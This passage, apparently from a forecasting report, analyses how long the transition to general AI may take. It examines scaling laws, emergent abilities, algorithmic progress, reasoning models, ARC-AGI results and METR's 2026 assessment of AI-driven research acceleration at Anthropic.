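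Better prediction can also fail to improve reasoning. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every category that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, from medical abstracts to film subtitles. But it did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and on four of the 62 tasks in another collection, including two that tested mathematical induction and logical arguments. These tests are small, and some of the results may be noise. Still, the number of exceptions involving logic and mathematics is a problem for anyone who equates prediction with intelligence. Developers later made rapid progress in both areas with reasoning models.

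Some abilities barely affect the loss. A model can predict the next word of an encyclopaedia without remembering yesterday's conversation, so this kind of training does little to develop long-term memory. Even if the loss fell all the way to E, GPT-5's score for storing memories could still be zero.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), by a group mostly from Google, reported that many abilities do not improve as smoothly as loss. If they did, forecasters could extend the curves to estimate a date for general AI. The paper called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a chart, the score stays near the level of guessing as models grow and then rises sharply. The table gives some of the paper's examples, with the scale at which each ability first appeared.

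| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering MMLU questions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10^23 |
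| Answering MMLU questions | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Gopher and Chinchilla passed the MMLU threshold with the same compute, although one had four times as many parameters as the other, so compute again explains the result better than size. The first row shows that neither fully explains performance. Writing out the steps began to help with 8-digit sums in a network more than 4,000 times smaller than the one that first managed 5-digit sums without written steps. The two tests differ because the small model had special training, but a change of method clearly substituted for an enormous increase in scale.

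The last row gives the strongest reason to try larger models before concluding that a new design is needed. GPT-3 could not do the word-meaning test, and its makers suggested that its design might be at fault. Google then trained PaLM, a much larger model with the same basic design, and it scored well above guessing. People who say today that some missing ability needs a new design may be making the same mistake. They may also be right, since one success doesn't show that scale fixes everything.

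In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued that the jumps were largely a product of how researchers score models. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of an answer right, and its accuracy on each digit improves steadily. At 50% accuracy per digit, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. That rises to 33% at 80% accuracy and 77% at 95%. The score appears to jump although nothing sudden happened inside the model. Under a scoring rule that gives partial credit, the score rises steadily.

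Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. On six tasks where scores jumped suddenly, they found that the loss was already improving in models that still scored close to chance. But they also pointed to jumps on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get partly right.

Later studies partly supported each side. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who plotted abilities against training loss instead of model size. On certain tasks, performance began to rise only once the loss fell below a particular value, even with continuous scoring. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an artificial memory task, where models of different sizes, except the smallest, gained the same ability at about the same loss. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats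 abrupt improvement on particular tasks as hard to predict from smaller models.

Sudden changes also occur within a single training run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Olsson and colleagues' analysis of 34 small transformers. After 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Using earlier text lowered the models' loss by less than 0.15 before the change and by about 0.4 after it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that abrupt changes are not limited to very large networks.

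Schaeffer's group was probably right about many of the most striking charts, but wrong if their argument is taken to mean that all abilities improve gradually. Whichever side is right, the length of the transition is hard to predict. Researchers can predict the loss of a model they have not yet trained, but they usually learn which loss brings a given ability only after a model has reached it. The Epoch Capabilities Index can still rise steadily because the jumps on different benchmarks come at different times, but a steady average can't be used to predict when the last missing ability will arrive.

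### Whether complex data are enough

If intelligence comes from learning to predict complex patterns, a network might develop it without training on any human writing. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* using cellular automata, very simple systems that can produce complicated behaviour.

Their automata are rows of cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Some rules soon make every cell the same, some produce repeating stripes, and some produce what looks like noise. A few produce lasting structures that interact in complicated ways, and one of these, Rule 110, can in principle carry out any computation.

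Zhang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2's network, each on the output of one rule. They then froze each network's inner layers and trained only its input and output layers on three new tasks. Two were puzzles about coloured shapes that change from one picture to the next, and the third was predicting the next move in games between strong chess players. Networks trained on more complex rules generally did better. Uniform and repeating rules gave poor results, but so did some of the most chaotic ones, which the researchers took as a sign of a "sweet spot" between order and noise. They conjectured that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity".

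The experiment gives only limited support to the conclusion that intelligence arises from complexity. Nearly all the networks eventually solved the shape puzzles, so the researchers compared how quickly they learned. Learning a puzzle faster is useful, but it is far from general intelligence. The chess task measured whether a network could predict a player's move, which is not the same as playing well. The networks were also small, and each was trained on only one rule.

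Two studies from 2026 brought the idea closer to real language models. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used grids of cells with ten possible values, whose rules came from small random neural networks. They trained language models of up to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of this output before training them on ordinary text. The models' perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, ended up to 6% lower than without the extra stage. This corresponds to a drop in loss of about 0.06, close to the predicted difference between GPT-3 and Chinchilla. The automata also worked better as a first stage than the same amount of ordinary text. Simpler patterns worked best for computer code, and more complex ones for mathematics and web pages. Reasoning improved modestly, with the share of school mathematics problems solved within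 32 attempts rising from 36.6% to 37.9%.

Seven months later, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that much of this gain depended on how developers set the random numbers that fill a network before training. With the original settings, the automata gave a 5.4% improvement. With better starting numbers, both kinds of model improved, but the ones without automata improved more and the gap closed.

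They also tested whether automata were worth the compute. Under every fixed budget they tried, using all of it on ordinary text gave a loss at least as low as using some of it on automata, even when they had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them many times. Automata helped when they were added on top of the normal budget and text was very scarce, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens, a tiny amount for a modern model. The networks also lost what they had learned from the automata once they were trained on text. The largest model had 881 million parameters, so the study doesn't directly refute the results of Lee and colleagues at 3 billion. But it makes those results much less persuasive, because Lee's group did not test other starting numbers.

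So models learn little from complexity alone. The content of the data clearly matters, as Chinchilla's extra text shows, but the useful complexity in a library comes with facts, arguments and descriptions of the world, which a row of cells lacks.

### Whether too much complexity could be harmful

Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Over the Edge of Chaos?* that AI could become so complex that its performance levels off or becomes erratic before it reaches general intelligence. They draw on a theory that the brain works best on the border between order and disorder, and that crossing the border can lead to conditions such as epilepsy. If AI has a similar border, the transition could stall no matter how much compute developers buy.

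Their evidence is a simulation with no AI systems in it. Each simulated system is a list of between 2 and 20 benchmark scores, which start at random values between 0 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. At each step the scores tend to rise by a small random amount. The average score stands for the system's complexity. Once the average passes 0.8, each score instead moves up or down at random.

The simulated systems became unstable above a score of 0.8 because the researchers, who call this threshold "an arbitrary marker", wrote the program that way. Their method for detecting instability caught about 63% of cases with two benchmarks and 96% with twenty. A program of this kind can show what instability would look like if it happened, but not that it will happen, since a different rule for scores above 0.8 would produce a different outcome.

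A high score is also a doubtful sign of complexity, because Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. The authors don't expect language models to cross the threshold. They think the models of 2024 were more likely to level off for other reasons, such as shallow reasoning and a shortage of good text. One reason they gave, that a language model can't use more computation on a harder problem, no longer holds for reasoning models.

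In the journal version, Susnjak and colleagues (2026) compare their detection method with two established ones and cite the uneven abilities of language models as a real-world parallel. But uneven abilities need not be unstable. A model can be good at mathematics and bad at running a shop without either ability fluctuating between versions. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measured. Its total of 57% is below the simulated threshold, so this doesn't refute the idea, but there is no sign yet of the instability that the simulation assumes.

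### How much the claim about scale can tell a forecaster

Of the three claims, only the one about scale has held up, and in a weaker form than Grossman needed. Increasing parameters, text and compute together has kept making models more capable, sometimes at tasks where experts had blamed the models' design for their failures. It is still unclear whether scaling is enough for general AI, and some sceptics think it never will be. Grossman's condition for a short transition was that intelligence "does indeed arise from complexity". The evidence suggests that a good deal of it does, but that scaling is expensive.

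The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much more compute it takes to reduce a model's loss. With the corrected values, halving the loss that comes from limited model size takes about 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the loss that comes from limited training text takes about 6.7 times as much text. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so halving all the avoidable loss takes about 50 times as much compute, or about 90 times with the published values.

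If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, each halving takes two and a half to three years. If algorithms also become three times more efficient every year, it takes about a year and a half. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year and algorithms don't improve, it takes about ten years. Each halving also lowers the loss by half as much as the one before. Starting from Chinchilla's 0.16, the first would lower it by 0.08 and the second by 0.04.

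On this scale, Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in effective compute is a little more than two halvings. Nobody knows whether two halvings would take AI from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. If the missing abilities appear at a loss only slightly below today's, the transition could end abruptly and soon, perhaps before forecasters notice anything unusual in the curves. If learning on the job and long-term memory hardly depend on the loss, lowering it further would not supply them, and the length of the transition would depend on when someone finds another way to do so.

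## Better algorithms, and abilities that scale may not supply

Better algorithms let developers train a model of a given ability with less compute, probably several times less each year. Occasionally they also give models an ability that larger networks had been slow to develop, as reasoning training did in 2024. If general AI needs another advance like that, such as one that lets a model learn on the job, the length of the transition depends mostly on when someone finds it.

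### Measuring progress in algorithms

Researchers measure how fast algorithms improve by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares how well about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. It adapts the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each token counts for more in later years. In the best-fitting version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold improvement each year.

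Predicting text is a narrow target, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so each year reaching a given score took about a sixth of the compute needed the year before.

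*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, gives the highest estimate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of a benchmark index, it draws a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold a year on an average weighted by the author's judgement.

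Anson Ho, who worked on the first two studies, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He guessed tenfold a year, but said his guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (with later data) |
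| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold | 2 to 200 (forecast for the next year) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

If training compute also grows fivefold a year, Davidson's 10,000-fold gap takes 4 years to cross when algorithms improve twofold a year, 3.4 years at threefold, 2.4 years at tenfold and 1.7 years at fiftyfold. The wide disagreement about algorithms therefore changes the answer by only a couple of years, as long as spending keeps rising.

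### Why the estimates disagree

The simplest reason is a shortage of data, since developers rarely publish how much compute they use. Ho, Denain and colleagues had only four models in each Llama family. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly improvement, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and a 20-fold improvement. When k is lower, compute seems to help less, so the formula attributes more of the progress to algorithms. A line fitted to only a few models can also give an absurd rate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which works out to a 244-million-fold improvement per year.

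MIRI's figures are high partly because they measure catching up to existing models. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the large model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an ability, but it doesn't produce the first model that has the ability. So neither 16 nor 60 belongs in a calculation of when general AI will first appear.

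Better data may also explain much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI's review found the two models' designs too similar to explain a gain that large. Over those years, developers moved from training on raw web pages to training on text they had filtered, rewritten or generated.

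Some algorithmic improvements only bring large gains at large scale, which makes progress hard to forecast. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each had saved. Most saved less than half. They then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that all the innovations they studied together made training 3,360 times more compute-efficient. The switch to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and text account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

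These experiments were tiny, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating their results across about five orders of magnitude. But if it is even partly right, algorithms will seem to improve more slowly once developers stop enlarging their training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency at a fixed 10^18 FLOP doubled about every 13 months, and that nearly all of this gain came from the transformer. If spending stopped growing and algorithms improved at that pace, crossing the 10,000-fold gap would take 8.8 years, compared with 6.1 years if they still improved threefold a year.

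A rate between three and ten seems a fair guess while compute is growing quickly. After that, the lower end is probably too optimistic.

### Models trained to reason

OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The company began with an ordinary language model and then used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its steps. A program checks each final answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns to check its work and abandon approaches that fail. It also writes much more before answering, so it uses more compute on every question.

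Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more ordinary training GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much, although o1's training probably used less than 20% more compute than GPT-4o's. Across several models and three benchmarks, the estimated gain from reasoning models centred on about tenfold.

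Researchers disagree about how much of this gain came from training. Epoch AI compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude and attributed the gain about equally to better training and longer answers. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by Ord, used the same data and concluded that most of it came from longer answers. The newer Claude wrote two to three times as much as the older one even with extended thinking turned off, and Epoch AI counted the benefit of that extra writing as part of the gain from training. Ord compared answers of equal length, which seems the fairer test. The distinction matters because a developer has to pay for longer answers every time someone asks a question, whereas training is a one-time expense.

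In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested whether reasoning models had changed the pace of progress. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and checked which best predicted later ones. Progress had clearly sped up on three of four measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests). The best description was a separate straight line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models.

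The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, models must write working machine-learning code within five attempts and without outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI had earlier found little or no benefit from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, and scores on tests of fiction writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken barely improved. The acceleration is real, but it is best documented in work that suits the training.

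The cause is less certain than the speed-up. Ho, Denain and colleagues date the change on their combined score to April 2024, five months before o1. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so the exact month is weak evidence. Still, several things changed in 2024, and reasoning training may not explain all of the speed-up.

### Why the gains may slow

The compute used for reasoning training grew fast because it started small. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as it had for o1 four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* points out that this pace can't continue once reasoning training makes up a large share of total training compute. From then on it can grow only as fast as the total, which the article estimates grows about fourfold a year.

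Ord's arithmetic shows that scaling up reasoning training is inexpensive at first, then abruptly becomes expensive. If reasoning training adds 1% to the cost of the original training, making it ten times larger raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the original cost, an increase of 9%. Another factor of ten raises the total to 2, and the next raises it to 11, so the developer pays 5.5 times as much for a gain that at first cost only 9% more. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had already reached the point where the two kinds of training cost the same.

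Ord also thinks reinforcement learning is a poor use of compute. From OpenAI's charts, he estimates that raising a typical score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, but only 100 times as much for answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that he based these estimates on a few points from charts with no numbers on one axis, and that newer training methods raise scores more for the same increase in compute. It adds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, so long answers do not stay expensive.

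By September 2026, the expected slowdown had not shown up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest measure. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month, 16 points more than GPT-5 had thirteen months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That is about 15 points a year, no slower than before. Ord's objection about cost still looks sound, but forecasts that the end of cheap reasoning training would soon end rapid progress were premature.

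### What larger models may still lack

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. We can infer little about timing from this, because someone who thinks one modest addition is missing would give the same answer as someone who doesn't expect AGI until 2100. Most respondents had also seen only the first reasoning models. For these reasons, the sceptics' specific arguments are more useful than the survey result.

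Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving software team, emphasises the ability to learn from experience. You cannot tell a model something once and expect it to retain the information a month later. Developers could keep training the model on its daily work, but training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before. Psychologists described this "catastrophic forgetting" in 1989, and there is still no general solution.

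Reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem, because the model learns very little from each attempt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord calculates that if a task takes a million tokens and the model learns only whether it succeeded, it gets at most one bit of information. A person who fails at a month-long project usually learns several things that went wrong. Developers can partly address this by scoring intermediate steps, but someone has to decide what counts as a good step.

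François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, is more concerned with how much experience learning takes. In a 2019 paper he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a program that plays chess well after millions of games may be skilled without being very intelligent. Language models compare badly with people on this measure. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly 10,000 times as many. But a trained model can pick up a new pattern from two or three examples in its prompt. It does not retain the pattern after the conversation ends, so at least part of this problem is again one of memory.

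Karpathy's other argument is about reliability. At Tesla, he found that going from 90% to 99% took about as much work as reaching 90% had, and that reaching 99.9% took as much again. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a related argument that small error rates compound. If a model has a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, it gets through 1,000 tokens without one only 37% of the time. This argument depends on models being unable to correct their mistakes, but reasoning models often do correct them, and the lengthening time horizons would be hard to explain if they didn't.

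The measurements support Karpathy better than LeCun. The model that finished 12-hour tasks half the time reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 70 minutes. If it failed at a constant rate per hour, it would have reached 80% on tasks of nearly four hours. Some of its failures must therefore come from kinds of work it does badly at any length, and practice at longer tasks alone may not fix those. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a common view that a system able to plan and correct itself for weeks should soon manage months. A reader replied that junior programmers who can finish a major feature alone are not necessarily ready to plan a million-line project. The reader seems right that the longer job needs different skills.

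Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks handle cases that resemble their training examples but struggle to apply general rules to unfamiliar ones. He wants developers to combine them with programs that follow explicit rules. In 2025 he drew attention to an Apple experiment on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Reasoning models solved it with a few discs, but their accuracy collapsed with more. Critics replied that ten discs take 1,023 moves and that the models failed partly because they had to write out such a long answer. A model allowed to write and run a short program can solve the puzzle for any practical number of discs. Marcus sees this as support for his hybrid approach. He has a point, but if a hybrid is just a network that can run code, developers already have one, and the lack of one is no longer holding up the transition.

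LeCun thinks the deepest gap is in understanding the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, and notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He wants systems that learn from video to predict what will happen in general terms, without predicting every pixel. Physical understanding would matter a great deal for robots. Under a definition of general AI that covers only intellectual work, it matters only if that work requires it, and models' progress in mathematics and programming suggests that much of the work does not.

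### Three rounds of ARC-AGI

Chollet's tests are the best check on these arguments, because he designed them to be easy for people and hard for systems that depend on what they have already seen. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

| Version | What it adds | Best AI score near release | Later score |
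|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Finding a new rule from a few examples | About 20% (winner of a 2020 contest) | o3: 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Several rules that interact or depend on context | Under 5% | Gemini 3 Deep Think: about 85% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Exploring a small world with no instructions or stated goal | Under 1% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

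If mastery means a score of about 85%, the first version took five years to master and the second took eleven months. The third took less than six months with the more favourable harness, but Astra had not mastered it with the standard one.

Some of this progress took a lot of computation. OpenAI used 172 times as much computation to raise an early version of o3 from 75.7% to 87.5% on the first test. Ord finds that OpenAI's reasoning models typically need about 100 times as much computation per puzzle to climb from 20% to 80%. By Chollet's own definition, a score that takes this much computation is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same score reached with less. Developers also train models for well-known tests. Even so, language models came to solve unfamiliar puzzles through reasoning training and more computation per puzzle, so anyone who said in 2023 that they would need an entirely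 different design was wrong.

Keeping Astra's earlier reasoning between requests raised its ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points, with no change to the model. So a large part of what Astra lacked under the standard conditions was a record of that reasoning, which ordinary software could supply.

This gives limited support to the idea that the transition could be short. A game in ARC-AGI-3 is short enough for the record to remain useful, and the game responds to every move. In a job, the record grows for months, most of it is irrelevant on any given day, and nobody says which mistake lost a customer. The ARC tests have weakened the claim that models can't reason about new problems, but they provide little evidence against the claim that models can't learn continually, because no version measures whether a system improves at its work over several months.

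### How long a new method would take

The transformer shows how long a new design can take to change the field. Eight Google researchers published it in June 2017 as a better way to translate languages. OpenAI used it a year later for its first GPT model, followed by GPT-2 in February 2019 and the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. GPT-3, which Grossman took as the start of the transition, came about three years after the transformer was published.

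Most of those three years went into scaling. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 14,000 times as much as the larger translation model of 2017. Researchers also had to discover that the design was worth scaling, since its advantage over older networks was smaller in small models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* finds more broadly that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A good idea may therefore look unimpressive in the small experiments that researchers run first.

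A new method would probably spread faster now, because the data centres already exist and companies watch one another closely. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023 and released o1 in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that was nearly as good. But reasoning training was easier to adopt than the transformer because developers could add it to models they had already built. A method for continual learning might also be added to existing models, or it might require new networks, new chips and a different way of serving millions of users whose copies of the model no longer match.

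These two cases suggest that a convincing result takes one to three years to reach wide use, but they don't show how long the result itself will take. Attention, the mechanism at the heart of the transformer, dates from 2014 and took only three years to mature. Catastrophic forgetting has been a known problem for more than 35 years. Far more people and compute are now available to work on it, and AI increasingly helps with the research, so progress may be faster than the historical record suggests. But a forecast that general AI will arrive by 2030 assumes either that current methods can be extended to cover memory and reliability, or that someone will demonstrate the missing method by about 2028.

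## AI that speeds up AI research

AI already does much of the work of developing new AI, and this is probably making the newest models improve faster. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year or more earlier, and that AI accounted for most of the speedup. If every improvement brings the next one sooner, the transition could end within a year or two. Alternatively, AI could give research a large one-time speedup, after which the pace levels off because ideas get harder to find and there are too few chips to test them. The published evidence supports some speedup but doesn't establish whether the acceleration will continue.

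### When the loop can sustain itself

Researchers develop algorithms in a cycle. They have an idea, write code to test it, train a model and study the result. AI now writes much of the code. If this leads to better algorithms, the next model can take over more of the cycle. Davidson's model of AI progress includes this feedback loop along with slower ones through chip design and the wider economy.

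Research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Suppose AI does all of a company's research on a fixed stock of chips. An algorithm that needs half as much computation lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last one if it requires less than twice as much work. If it requires more than that, it takes longer, and the acceleration stops.

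Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative research brought about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.74 times (2^(1/1.25)) as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers can do that work in 13% less time, so the feedback loop accelerates.

However, AI researchers also need compute for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

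labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute stays fixed, doubling the labour raises output by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The next doubling of efficiency still requires 1.74 times as much work, so it takes 19% longer than the last. The table compares the two cases, assuming the first doubling takes eight months.

| Case | Extra output after each doubling of efficiency | Months for three successive doublings |
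|---|---|---|
| Only labour matters | 2 times | 8, 7, 6 |
| Labour and a fixed amount of research compute | 1.46 times | 8, 9.5, 11.3 |

With fixed compute, the loop would accelerate only if each doubling of research produced more than about 1.8 doublings of efficiency. The calculation probably understates the feedback, because better algorithms make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. But the data behind the 1.25 figure are poor, and small changes in that figure or in the exponents determine whether the loop accelerates or fades.

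Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill discussed a model for METR of whether the feedback from AI speeding up AI research could be strong enough to sustain itself. A September 2026 paper led by Cunningham found that it was not yet strong enough. Weaker feedback can still speed up research considerably for a time, so the pace of research could double without contradicting that finding.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

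The best evidence on how much AI helps comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

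The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

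Part of the acceleration shows up only in models that Anthropic has not released. The technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. With public models alone, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes, someone could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

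METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers at the company told METR that AI mostly assisted them and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although they described "signs of life".

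METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, compute for training or experiments, or further improvements to algorithms. It found no clear bottleneck. This is limited support for a short transition, because METR's view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view.

### What Anthropic removed

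Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other companies how to go faster. In the same statement, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

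His reasons are plausible, but outsiders now have to take much of the assessment on trust. They can see how METR arrived at 1.9, but not why it attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, the figure that matters most for the feedback loop.

METR's independence therefore matters more than usual. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Neither fact suggests that METR's estimate is wrong. But METR is in an awkward position for an evaluator, since by its own account criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access.

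### Anthropic's own estimate

In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, the company gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators.

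The two organisations therefore hardly disagree about the number. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, but it matters to Anthropic because of a threshold in its safety policy. The company would reach it if its models improved twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation could plausibly explain the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed an early-warning threshold, but that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

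### How firm the doubling is

METR got speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable ways of analysing the scores. When it included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Another possible reason is that Anthropic was catching up. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of the company's acceleration in the public record came from closing the gap with the leaders. The best score from any company on the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no such doubling by September 2026. Anthropic's unreleased models might change that, but other companies have unreleased models too.

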